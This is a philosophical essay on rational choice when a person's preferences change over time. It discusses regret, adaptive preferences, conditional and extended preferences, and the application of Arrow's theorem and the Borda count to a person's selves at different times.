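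But regret can also depend on lives that nobody could lead. Take the earlier case where a person would give the first life 0 and the second 20 whichever they led, so the second is clearly better. Suppose that in the second life they would also dream of an impossible third life, which they would give 100, while in the first they would be indifferent to it. Subtracting regret then gives the first life 0 − 20 = −20 and the second 20 − 80 = −60. A life the person would love ranks below one they would be indifferent to, because while living it they would dream of something better. Using regret only to break ties would avoid this.

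Bykvist's main objection is that the grid already includes regret. He borrows McKerlie's example of someone who is content with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to their best ideas. The regret does affect their well-being, but the number on the diagonal measures their attitude to their life as a whole, including the regret, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

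McKerlie also suggests that unsatisfied preferences might make a life worse even without painful feelings. Bykvist replies that if every unsatisfied comparative preference counted, people living their favourite life would be worse off for not getting their second choice instead of their third. They would also be worse off for favouring several lives, since they can live only one. Even if we count only the alternatives people rank above the life they have, Bykvist thinks that missing something good isn't a harm in itself. This seems right about whether a life is good or bad, but a tie-breaker only has to make one life better than another. If two people favour their lives equally and have the same feelings about them, it isn't obviously wrong to think the one who got their first choice did slightly better.

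The exchange continued in the same journal. In *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being* (2007), McKerlie examined the main accounts of how to choose for a time when one's values will be different. In his reply, *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007), Bykvist accepted most of McKerlie's criticisms of other theories, including the present-aim theory, and some of the difficulties McKerlie had raised for his own theory.

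### Changing one's wants to fit the world

The most serious objection to the diagonal is that, if all that matters is how much people favour the life they have, those who can choose what to want can do as well by coming to like their circumstances as by improving them. Bricker accepts this consequence. He sums up prudence in two instructions, "Make the world conform to your preferences!" and "Make your preferences conform to the world!", which he regards as two sides of the same thing.

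The diagonal doesn't recommend every change of this kind. It rejects the slave pill, because the slave's own life has a negative utility. But Bricker also imagines a *complacency pill*, which makes people completely satisfied with their lives whatever happens, and the diagonal seems to recommend it even to those who now find the idea abhorrent. He answers that taking the pill would be a kind of suicide, because after such a sharp break in preferences, the satisfied person who wakes up would be somebody else. This may be true of a pill that changes almost everything a person cares about. But Bricker thinks personal identity may come in degrees, and the attitudes of the philosopher in his example also change extensively in Wyoming. The more weight we give to such breaks, the weaker the case for moving there.

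Those who think a good life must also be worthwhile have a simpler answer: a life of drugged contentment is worth less than an ordinary one, however much the person favours it. This doesn't help when both lives are worthwhile, as in an example from *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey 2018). Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last few tests and become one, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her want to be a pilot instead. If she would want to be a pilot exactly as much as she now wants to be an astronaut, the diagonal makes the options equally good. Counting only well-informed preferences wouldn't change this, because the pill could alter those too. But Dorsey thinks it would be imprudent for her not to become an astronaut.

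Dorsey agrees that Faith would be equally well off either way, but he thinks her reasons depend on the particular things that are good for her, not on how well off she would be. Being an astronaut is good for her, given what she wants and will go on wanting unless she takes the pill. Being a pilot would become good for her only if she took the pill, so it can't be a reason to take it. He calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning neither prudent nor imprudent.

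This protects Faith's ambition, but it is less plausible in other cases. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) describes a man who badly wants to be taller but can't change his height. He would be much better off if he could come to like his height, and it is hard to believe that prudence gives him no reason to do so. Dorsey suggests that a person's overall level of well-being might itself provide weak reasons. But the man's reason to change seems to grow stronger as his desire to be taller does. Dorsey also allows that prudence may give no determinate answer when nothing settles what a person's preferences would be apart from the choice. That may be true of the philosopher, who will acquire new preferences whether in Oxford or in Sweden.

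Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, argues that people who adapt their desires to their circumstances are no less prudent than people who change their circumstances to fit their desires. Heathwood thinks Faith's case misleads us because people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. To remove these influences, Heathwood imagines Riesen, who has to paint his new house white or grey. Riesen now prefers white, but he would come to prefer grey if he thought about it for longer, even without learning anything new. He will be equally happy with whichever colour he chooses. If a preference that depends on an act can't count in favour of that act, Riesen should pick white at once, but surely it doesn't matter what he does.

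Another of Heathwood's cases is harder for Dorsey. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. He doesn't now care about the weather, or about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. He should clearly take the drug that will make him like the cold, but he will have that preference only if he takes it.

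Steven's case shows that preferences that depend on the choice can still give people reasons. It doesn't show that they count as much as preferences people already have, because Steven has no existing preference about the weather for the new one to replace. Riesen does have an existing preference, but it is new and trivial. Heathwood sets aside how long Faith has wanted to be an astronaut because Dorsey's argument isn't supposed to depend on it. But if unfinished projects have a claim on later selves, as Dorsey argues elsewhere, Faith's long-held ambition could be a good reason to take the tests.

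Yu defends the diagonal's result differently, arguing that the case as people imagine it isn't a tie. People assume that Faith, like them, wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, avoid artificial changes to her mind and live a meaningful life. Suppose her wish to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her wish to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, for a total of 8. The pill gives her a satisfied desire of strength 5 but frustrates the wish of strength 3, for a total of 2. If the pill also gave her a satisfied desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, the total would be 5, still less than 8. Yu accepts that Faith should be neutral if she has no such further desires, just as a child could be neutral between getting the chocolate ice cream she wants and coming to want vanilla and getting that.

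This explains much of the reaction to Faith's case, but Yu's figures count the wish to keep her ambition as frustrated after she has taken the pill. If the pill removed that wish too, a concurrentist would no longer subtract anything for it. With her new desire to be rid of her ambition, the pill would also score 8, and the options would tie again. To break the tie, Yu would have to count a desire that Faith no longer has.

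The disagreement would matter to Fernando if he could influence his later values. Suppose joining a group of committed donors would ensure that he still cared about charity in retirement. If he signs the form and joins, both his present and retired selves will give the result a utility of 8. If he stays out and lets his values change, his present self will give the result 6 for thirty years and his retired self will give it 9 for twenty, an average of 7.2. On Bricker's theory, he should then sign and join, although he should stay out if he couldn't affect his later values. On Dorsey's view, the retired Fernando's commitment to charity can't be a reason to join, because he would have that commitment only if he joined. He would have to use the preferences he would have if he didn't join, and if he weighted those by strength and duration, they would still favour leaving the money to his children.

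## Conditional preferences as a way out

The rules so far take conflicting preferences as given, and then weigh them or leave some out. Another approach is to look more closely at what the person wants. People who say they want to be married may mean that they want it only if they would still want it once married. If so, their preference doesn't conflict with a later preference to be single.

The phrase "conditional preference" can mean a wish that lapses if some condition fails. It can also mean a person's current ranking of pairs, each combining an outcome with the attitude the person will then have towards it.

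### Wishes that lapse

Parfit calls desires like the child's wish for a roller coaster ride at fifty "conditional on their own persistence". Another example is wanting to swim when the moon rises tonight, but only if one still wants to swim then. Parfit thinks many desires are conditional in this way when people expect to enjoy getting what they want, or to be upset if they don't. Once the desire has gone, they can no longer expect either.

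Other desires don't depend on the person still having them later. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then.

Bricker uses this distinction in his theory of prudence. Someone ordering a huge dinner wants dessert afterwards, but will be too full to want it when the time comes. In Bricker's theory, people have preferences between whole possible worlds, which include what they will want in them. The diner therefore has to compare eating an unwanted dessert with not eating one. If the wish for dessert was conditional on still wanting it, the diner already prefers to go without, and the earlier and later preferences agree.

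Treating such a wish as unconditional can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the diner wants dessert with a strength of 5 for an hour beforehand, but would then want to avoid it with a strength of 10 for the ten minutes it takes to eat. Multiplying strength by minutes gives 300 for ordering it and 100 against. But if the wish was conditional, the 300 shouldn't count.

We can test whether a wish is conditional by asking what the person wants to happen if they stop having it. Bricker describes a man who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that will bring him fame after his death. He finishes it, falls fatally ill, and calmly decides that he doesn't care about posthumous fame. Bricker thinks that if someone had asked the man in his youth whether to leave publication to his altered later self, he would have answered "definitely not!" His earlier wish was therefore unconditional, and it really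 does conflict with his last one.

People may not have considered this question before someone asks it. The blog post *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that a child who wants to be a fireman has an unconditional desire but hasn't thought it through, and simply assumes that the desire will last. The post replies that treating the desire as conditional explains why the adult who has lost it is no worse off. The disagreement matters little if we use the wishes people would have after considering Bricker's question. But if we use the wishes they actually had, Harman's view implies that the child and the adult are in conflict.

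### Satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

Any rule that adds up satisfied and frustrated desires also needs a score for desires that lapse. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses Tom, who wants to eat but then loses his appetite. Whether he eats anyway to avoid offending his host or goes to bed, it seems wrong to call his earlier desire satisfied or frustrated. But on the standard view it has to be one or the other, because a desire is satisfied if what the person desires comes true and frustrated if it doesn't.

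Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley therefore reject the standard view. They argue that every desire has an object and a condition, and that the desire is *cancelled* if the condition fails. The condition need not be about the desire itself. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) gives another example, a child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas.

Some philosophers instead make the condition part of what the person desires, so that Tom wants it to be true that he eats if he still wants to. This would be a mistake if we read "if" as in elementary logic, where an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, because Tom would then satisfy his desire by losing his appetite. If satisfied desires benefit people, they could improve their lives by forming conditional desires and then losing them. It makes more sense to give a cancelled desire a score of zero.

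Shaw defends the standard view by separating two meanings of "satisfied". It can mean that what the person wanted has come true, or that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats. If Tom eats to please his host, it is true that he eats, but eating isn't what ended his hunger. This distinction removes the apparent contradiction but leaves open how to score Tom's desire. If he goes to bed, the desire is unsatisfied in both senses, so a rule that subtracts points for unsatisfied desires would count this against him. To combine preferences, we still need something like McDaniel and Bradley's third category.

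Shaw also asks what makes a desire conditional on its own persistence, and suggests that such a desire gives nobody a reason to satisfy it once the person has lost it. Shaw appeals to reasons because people who lose any desire, conditional or not, no longer want the thing. Once someone has lost the desire for a moonlit swim, it gives nobody a reason to arrange one. But if a woman wanted David Bowie's *Heroes* played at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though she no longer wants anything.

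This seems right, but we can't use it to decide which wishes to ignore. If a conditional wish is one that gives no reason once it has gone, we have to know whether a wish still matters before we can call it conditional. Bricker's question is more useful because it is about something the person wants.

### The marriage case as four pairs

In the marriage case, the person will regret either choice. Bykvist guesses that many people now want marriage only if they would still want it once married. But the exact condition matters. Suppose a bachelor wants to be married at forty only if he still wants it at forty. If he stays single, he will still want it, so his wish will be frustrated. If he instead wants to be married only if he would want it once married, the condition fails whatever he does, because he would regret marrying. His wish then lapses, so staying single doesn't frustrate it.

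With the latter condition, his two possible selves no longer conflict, but he still doesn't know what to do. If he marries, he will wish he were single, but if he were single, he would want to be married. So if his wish to be single has the same kind of condition, it lapses too. Neither wish then gives him a reason to choose one life over the other.

A ranking of pairs can settle the choice. Suppose two people in this situation give the four possible pairs these utilities today:

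| Pair | Person with a conditional wish to marry | Person with an ideal of marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Married and wanting to be married | 10 | 10 |
| Married and wanting to be single | 1 | 5 |
| Single and wanting to be married | 4 | 3 |
| Single and wanting to be single | 6 | 2 |

Both people would most like to be married and to want to be married. Neither can have this, because each will want whichever option they didn't choose, so only the two middle rows are possible. The person with the conditional wish should stay single, by 4 to 1, and the person with the ideal should marry, by 5 to 3.

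This method doesn't require the person to compare the strengths of different selves' preferences, because all the numbers in a column belong to the self who is choosing. Only the ranking of the two possible pairs matters. People have this ranking before they choose, so they can use it without predicting their choice. Bykvist's grid leaves this ranking out because it has no row for someone who hasn't yet chosen.

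If people aren't sure how they will change, the other pairs matter too. Suppose the person with the conditional wish thinks there is a probability *p* that they would want to be married after marrying, but is still certain that they would regret staying single. Marrying is then worth

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*,

which is more than 4 if *p* is above one third.

The method also gives a simple answer to Bricker's complacency pill. People who abhor artificial contentment can rank it below an ordinary life with some dissatisfaction, however satisfied the pill would make them. Similarly, Faith can rank being an astronaut who wants to be one above being a pilot who wants to be one.

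A note in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* suggests that such rankings matter even for whims. Suppose a pill could replace a whim someone can't satisfy with a wish they can. If they like having the frustrated whim at least as much as they would like having the satisfied wish, Dorsey doesn't share the judgement, which may seem obvious, that they should take the pill.

### Caring about one's future preferences

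Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* calls rankings of pairs *extended preferences*. Harsanyi hoped to use the same kind of ranking to compare different people's utilities. A person's *limited preferences*, by contrast, compare situations while the person's own preferences stay the same.

Voorhoeve argues that extended preferences matter because people care about what they will want. People committed to ending world poverty want to go on caring about it, and loving partners take steps to maintain their love. People who didn't care about their future values would have no such commitments. They could try to change their surroundings, but they wouldn't try to shape themselves. A conditional wish leaves out this concern for future values, since someone who wants to stay married only if they still want to may also very much want to go on wanting to.

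A stable ranking of pairs can resolve an ordinary change of taste. Voorhoeve gives the example of a woman who cares only about pleasure and is planning a birthday dinner. She prefers fish now but will prefer meat by then. If she foresees the change, the possible pairs are eating fish with a taste for meat and eating meat with a taste for meat. She ranks the second pair higher both now and later, because it gives her more pleasure, so she should book the steak house. Her extended preferences stay the same even though her limited preferences change. The same method works for tastes that switch back and forth, as long as the ranking of pairs stays the same.

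### Why ideals remain in conflict

An *ideal* is a preference that people want satisfied even at times when they no longer have it. Bykvist thinks ideals are characteristically unconditional in this way, and that this may be part of what makes them ideals. In the table, the person with an ideal of marriage prefers being married to being single, by 5 to 2, even for times when they want to be single. Bykvist's wish to be honest wouldn't lapse if he stopped caring about honesty, so it would conflict with what his later self wanted. An ideal in this sense doesn't have to be lofty, since Parfit's wish for the stranger to succeed also counts.

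We could try to remove the conflict by asking people to make their ideals conditional. Parfit shows the drawback with Nagel's example of a young man who values risk now but expects to value security and status later. Nagel says the man can either decide that his later values are worthless and ignore them, or treat all his values as preferences under the principle "Live in the life-style of your choice". In effect, the principle makes each value conditional on his having it at the time.

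If he adopted it, he would have to hesitate before signing a petition that might embarrass his more conservative later self. Parfit thinks this would be irrational if the young man believes his values can be better or worse justified. He would have to give equal weight to values he now thinks justified and values he now thinks contemptible. The young man can reasonably make his taste for risk conditional, but if he made a political conviction conditional, he would no longer be treating it as a conviction.

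### When the ranking of pairs changes

A ranking of pairs settles a conflict only if the person keeps the ranking. Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist. At art school he would keep his artist's preferences and remain poor. At business school he would acquire a banker's preferences and become successful. Voorhoeve scores Paul's current ranking from 0 (a struggling artist with a banker's preferences) to 1 (a successful artist with an artist's preferences).

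Paul now rates being a struggling artist with an artist's preferences at 0.8 and being a successful banker with a banker's preferences at 0.3, so by this ranking he should go to art school. But if he became a banker, he would rate the banker's life highest, at 1.

Voorhoeve considers two ways of measuring Paul's welfare. The first is to judge each life by the ranking Paul would have while living it, which makes the banker's life better, by 1 to 0.8. This measure leaves out his present interest in remaining someone who cares about art. The comparison also relies on the zero-one rule, since the banker's life scores 1 only because it is the best pair on the banker's own scale.

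If we use today's ranking throughout, the artist's life is better, 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose Paul becomes a banker anyway and could later change back. Today's ranking implies that changing back would make him better off, even though by then he would think it made him worse off. It is hard to see why values he has given up should determine how well off he is.

A weighted average of the rankings would have some of both problems. If Paul had an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten, the average could count evening classes in art appreciation as improving his welfare in the later years, even though he no longer saw any value in them. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and the ability to develop the values they want. But this list is meant as a public standard for questions of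 justice, and Paul may not be able to use it to decide which school to choose.

Paul could try to settle the matter at a higher level by ranking lives together with how he would rank pairs in them. But becoming a banker could change this higher ranking too. He would then need to rank those rankings, and so on. The regress stops only if he reaches a ranking that becoming a banker wouldn't change. The woman planning her birthday has such a ranking because she always ranks pairs by pleasure. Paul may not have one, and most people have no settled views beyond the first few levels.

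Complete descriptions don't guarantee that everyone will rank the pairs alike, so they don't guarantee that the regress stops. There may seem to be nothing left for two selves to disagree about once the descriptions include a person's tastes, upbringing and everything else that shapes their preferences. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) identifies this as an error. Paul's artistic training can affect how he ranks the pairs even if it is also part of what he is ranking, so the artist and the banker may still disagree after it is added to the descriptions.

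### The authority of today's ranking

If Paul follows today's ranking, his present self decides everything. This is especially clear in Fernando's case, because his values will change whether or not he signs the form. Both possible pairs therefore include his later wish to give the money to his children. If his utilities of 8 for opting in and 6 for staying out already take this into account, following his ranking of pairs is the same as following his present preference. In retirement he will rank the same two pairs in the opposite order, by 9 to 2.

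The present self may also have no useful ranking. Steven doesn't care now whether he will like the climate in Fargo, so he ranks his two pairs equally, although he should clearly take the drug that will make him like the cold. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden might also be unable to rank the two lives, and would then need another way to choose.

Today's ranking has a stronger claim when it rests on judgements about what is worth wanting. Parfit argues that people have to give priority to the values they now think best justified. If they foresee a particular change of mind and think the new view will be wiser, they have in effect changed their minds already. If they expect their judgement to get worse, they have no reason to defer to their later views. Parfit's example is poets who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

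One could object that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. Parfit takes this objection seriously, but points out that it would also be a reason to doubt one's values when other people disagree. The objection would support giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as oneself, not just to those of one's past and future selves.

This defence works for people who think their later values will be mistaken, but Fernando may not think that about providing for his children. Parfit notes that people can care strongly about only a few of the many things worth caring about, and that their concern can shift from one to another without any change in their judgements. If Fernando's concern will shift in this way, he can't dismiss his retired self's wish as an error, and he still has to decide how much say each self should have.

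## Treating the selves of different times as voters

Fernando could let his selves vote. Each self would rank the options, and a voting rule would combine the rankings into one. He then wouldn't have to put his selves' utilities on a common scale. Pettigrew also treats a person's selves as a group whose attitudes the person has to combine, but he rejects votes based on rankings.

Fernando has only two options, so the obvious rule is to follow the majority. One vote for each self gives a tie, but with one vote for each year, opting in wins by 30 to 20. Multiplying strength by duration gave the opposite result because his retired self will have the stronger preference, and votes don't measure strength.

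### A majority that goes round in a circle

Majority voting has another problem when there are three or more options. Suppose a woman inherits a field and has to make an irreversible choice between leaving it wild (A), farming it (B) and building on it (C). She expects her adult life to have three phases of equal length:

| Phase | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Early | A, B, C |
| Middle | B, C, A |
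| Late | C, A, B |

The early and late selves prefer A to B, the early and middle selves prefer B to C, and the middle and late selves prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whatever she chooses, two of her three selves would prefer the same other option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same three rankings to explain this "paradox of voting", which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

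She could compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which pair she started with. If she began with A and B, A would win and then lose to C. If she began with B and C, the final winner would be A, and if she began with A and C, it would be B.

Weighting the phases by duration usually doesn't help. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the shares of her adult life that the early, middle and late phases take up, so that *p* + *q* + *r* = 1. Then

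A beats B by 1 − *q* to *q*, B beats C by 1 − *r* to *r*, and C beats A by 1 − *p* to *p*.

All three results hold as long as each phase lasts less than half of the total time. For example, if the phases last 26, 18 and 16 years, A beats B by 42 to 18, B beats C by 44 to 16, and C beats A by 34 to 26.

If the early phase lasts exactly half the time, A and C tie. No option then beats A, but the results still don't form a ranking, because A beats B and B beats C without A beating C. If the early phase lasts more than half the time, its ranking wins on every pair. So if a woman spent 31 years in the early phase and 29 in the other two, her preferences from those 29 years would have no effect on the result.

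### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Applied to selves, his theorem is about five conditions on an aggregation rule:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the selves might have.
- *Ordering*: the rule always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
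- *Unanimity*: if every self strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the rule ranks *x* above *y*.
- *No dictator*: there is no self whose strict preferences the rule follows whatever the other selves want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the rule ranks *x* and *y* depends only on how each self ranks those two options.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of selves, no rule meets all five conditions. It is possible to meet any four of them:

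| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Ordering |
| Follow the present self | No dictator |
| Use one fixed ranking, whatever the selves want | Unanimity |
| Borda count (explained below) | Independence |
| Majority vote, but only for lives in which it produces no circle | Unrestricted domain |

Many combinations of rankings never produce a circle, so a person whose selves disagree isn't necessarily stuck. The theorem rules out a general rule that uses only rankings and meets the other conditions in every life. Giving some selves more votes than others doesn't avoid this result. Gaertner (2018) points out in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem* that Arrow's framework easily allows for voters of unequal importance, because we can count one voter several times.

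Pettigrew finds the ban on dictators plausible when the voters are selves. If Aneri always followed her present ranking, she could give no weight to how well police work would suit the person she would become. She would have a similar problem if she always followed her "best" self, the one at the height of her intellectual and moral powers.

Pettigrew is less sure about unanimity, because selves can agree for conflicting reasons. Suppose that at thirty a man wants to retire to a certain village because he loves sailing and believes it has a harbour. At sixty he still wants to, but only because he now hates boats and believes there is no harbour. Both selves prefer the village, but one of them must be wrong about the harbour. Pettigrew thinks that in such cases we should combine the selves' underlying reasons and not simply preserve their agreement.

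Some people could drop the unrestricted domain condition. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then always produces a ranking, provided the number of voters is odd. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other. For someone whose politics drift steadily from left to right, this would be the favourite of a self from the middle of their life.

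The woman's preferences aren't single-peaked on the line from wild to built-up land, because her late self likes the middle option, farming (B), least. If her late self ranked the options C, B, A instead, farming would win. If only her middle and late selves voted, B would tie with both A and C, even though both selves prefer C to A.

People can rely on single-peaked preferences only if they know roughly how their preferences will change. Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because we may have to choose a rule before we know what the voters prefer. Someone planning several decades ahead is often in that position.

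### When the voters are criteria

Philosophers and economists have applied Arrow's theorem within a single person before, but they usually treated the person's criteria as the voters, rather than the person's selves at different times. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, discussed evidence that people's preferences sometimes go in circles, and argued that we should expect this when people judge options by many criteria. If people prefer whichever option is better by most of their criteria, their preferences can form the same kind of circle as the majority preferences of Condorcet's voters.

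Gaertner gives an example from engineering. A designer has four options, *a* to *d*, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Weight | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |
| Power relative to weight | *c*, *b*, *d*, *a* |
| Cost | *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* |

*a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, and *d* beats *a*, each by two criteria to one. The designer could face this cycle in a single afternoon, without any change in preferences.

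Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to an individual decision-taker in a 1986 essay that takes its title from Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, examined the common assumption that individual choice is much easier to explain than collective choice. In Binder's *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, the voters are a person's different values or identities at one time. *Whose rights?* (2009) argues that Arrow's theorem applies as reasonably to individuals as to groups. It also comes closer to the problem of changing selves, because it disputes the claim that individuals have a coherence over time that groups lack.

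How far the theorem applies depends on whether the voters are criteria or times. Susan Hurley argued that it doesn't limit the weighing of moral values, because a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A rule for combining criteria therefore needn't work for every possible set of rankings (an unrestricted domain). Binder replies in effect that the rule should work for different people, whose values differ. The case for an unrestricted domain is stronger when the voters are times. Each self has only one ranking by definition, but the woman with the field could have any of several rankings at sixty, and she has to choose before she finds out which.

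People can also reflect on all their criteria at once. The designer can ask how much extra cost a lighter machine is worth, and may have a settled answer. The woman can ask how much her wishes at sixty should count against her present ones, but she answers as her present self and may answer differently at sixty.

### The Borda count and the careers example

The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for each place in a ranking. With five options, a voter's favourite gets five points, the next four, and so on down to one. The option with the highest average wins. In the field example, each option gets 3, 2 and 1 points from the three selves, so the options tie if the phases are equally long. If the phases last 26, 18 and 16 years and we multiply the points by years, A gets 128, B gets 122 and C gets 110. The Borda count therefore gives a ranking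 even though majority voting still produces a cycle.

The Borda count violates independence. Pettigrew shows this with two people, here called Ruth and Sam, who are each choosing between five careers: librarian, police officer, carpenter, actor and park ranger. Their values will change over the next two years, and each has two equally likely later selves. Their rankings are as follows:

| | Ranking, best first |
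|---|---|
| Ruth now | Police, librarian, carpenter, actor, ranger |
| Ruth later, first possibility | Librarian, police, actor, carpenter, ranger |
| Ruth later, second possibility | Librarian, ranger, police, carpenter, actor |
| Sam now | Police, carpenter, ranger, actor, librarian |
| Sam later, first possibility | Librarian, actor, police, carpenter, ranger |
| Sam later, second possibility | Actor, carpenter, ranger, librarian, police |

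Each of Ruth's selves ranks librarian and police officer the same way as Sam's corresponding self. Both people now prefer police work, and all four possible later selves prefer library work. Independence therefore requires a rule to rank the two careers the same way for both people.

Only one of the two later selves will exist, so Pettigrew averages the present self's points with those of each possible later self, and then averages the two results:

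| | Librarian | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | ½ × (4 + 5)/2 + ½ × (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 | ½ × (5 + 4)/2 + ½ × (5 + 3)/2 = 4.25 |
| Sam | ½ × (1 + 5)/2 + ½ × (1 + 2)/2 = 2.25 | ½ × (5 + 3)/2 + ½ × (5 + 1)/2 = 3.5 |

So Ruth should prefer being a librarian, and Sam should prefer being a police officer. (Carpentry also scores 3.5 for Sam.)

The difference comes entirely from the present selves. Both people's possible later selves rank librarian an average of one and a half places above police officer. But Ruth now ranks police officer only one place above librarian, while Sam ranks it four places above. If we removed the other three careers, police officer and librarian would tie for both people.

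Pettigrew thinks the Borda count is right to treat Ruth and Sam differently. The number of options someone places between two others is a rough sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other, and a method that satisfies independence can't use it. He also thinks the usual objection to the Borda count fails here. Voters in an election can manipulate the count by falsely ranking a rival to their favourite last, but a person combining the preferences of their selves uses the rankings those selves really have.

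There is still a reason to accept Independence. Suppose Ruth adds customs officer to her list. Her present self ranks it between police officer and librarian, and both possible later selves rank it last. With six careers and a top score of six, police officer now gets 5.25, librarian 5 and customs officer only 3, so her choice changes from librarian to police officer. It is hard to believe that she should change her choice because she thought of a job she won't take.

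### Why rankings aren't enough

Pettigrew's main objection to voting is that places in a ranking are a poor measure of strength of preference. Ruth might now love the idea of police work and care little for the other four careers, while Sam might love all five and see only tiny differences between them. The Borda count would then treat Sam's preference for police work over library work as stronger than Ruth's, when it is much weaker.

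No other voting rule based on rankings would solve this problem. Pettigrew compares two groups of three voters, whom we can think of as the selves of two people:

| | First self | Second self | Third self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person: option *x* | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| One person: option *y* | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Another person: option *x* | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Another person: option *y* | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

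For both people, the first and third selves prefer *x* and the second prefers *y*. Any rule that uses only rankings therefore gives both people the same answer, although average utility is higher for *x* in one case and for *y* in the other. Pettigrew concludes that people who know their selves' utilities should combine those instead of the rankings.

This depends on being able to compare different selves' utilities. Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that using utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can compare them between individuals. Pettigrew thinks we can compare them between the selves of one person. But someone who can't predict how much a later self will care may still be able to predict what that self will prefer. Pettigrew allows that the Borda count may be a good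 method for people who have only rankings.

Grades offer a compromise. Suppose each of the woman's selves grades the three uses of her field:

| | Wild | Farm | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early self | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
| Middle self | Terrible | Excellent | Good |
| Late self | Acceptable | Poor | Good |
| Median | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good |

These grades are consistent with the rankings that produced the circle, but building has the highest median. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, choosing by the median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades instead of rankings. Nobody has to know how far apart "good" and "acceptable" are. But the selves have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade, which is a milder form of the problem of comparing utilities. If their standards can differ widely, the grades provide no more information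 than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

### How selves differ from citizens

Although selves can't lie about their rankings, people can sometimes change what they want. Pettigrew imagines someone in Ruth's position learning to dislike library work, so that it falls from second place to last. Librarian's score would drop from 4.5 to 3, and police officer would win with 4.25. Pettigrew doubts that people can easily do this, and doesn't consider the possibility a strong objection to the Borda count.

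People can also influence their later selves, which may be easier. If Fernando joined a group of committed donors and so kept his concern for charity, opting in would win by 50 years to none. Fernando can help decide what his later selves will want before they exist, whereas a citizen trying to win an election has to persuade voters who can already argue back. A majority produced this way is therefore weak evidence that he has treated his later self fairly.

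In some cases the choice determines who the voters will be. The philosopher's later self will vote for whichever of Oxford and Sweden the philosopher chooses, and in the marriage case the later self will vote against the choice. Arrow's theorem, however, assumes a fixed set of voters. Pettigrew's averaging deals with uncertainty about which later selves will exist, but Ruth's and Sam's later selves don't depend on the careers they choose.

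If we score each life using only the selves who would exist in it, and the philosopher's present self has no preference, Oxford and Sweden tie, even though the philosopher would love only the life in Sweden. If we instead let every possible later self vote on every life, majority preferences can form a cycle again, as in Bykvist's case of three lives.

The number of voters also depends on how we divide up time, since even a trivial change of preference creates another self. Suppose Fernando switches from golf to fishing halfway through his retirement. He then has two retired selves, and with one vote each they defeat his present self, who favors charity, by two to one. If he had changed hobbies before retiring, charity would have won by two to one. Counting years instead of selves avoids this absurdity, because his preferences about the money last just as long however often his hobbies change.

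We could divide time more finely. Laguzzi (2020), in *The Non-Democratic Side of Regular Sets*, imagines a person who wavers between two candidates before an election, and treats each instant as a voter. There are then infinitely many voters, and Peter Fishburn showed that Arrow's impossibility result doesn't hold for infinite populations. But the voting rules that avoid it depend on mathematical objects that nobody can explicitly construct, so they can't help someone make a decision. And even if we divided the woman's life into instants, for each use of her field there would still be another that she prefers for most of her life.

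Laguzzi considers the objection that this treats the instant of decision as special, and replies that its role is to combine the instants before it. In an election, officials count the votes and the losers have to accept the result. Here, the present self has to work out how the other selves would vote, count the votes and carry out the decision, even if it loses. The present self isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, since it can carry out a decision it voted against, but it could easily misjudge the count in its own favour.

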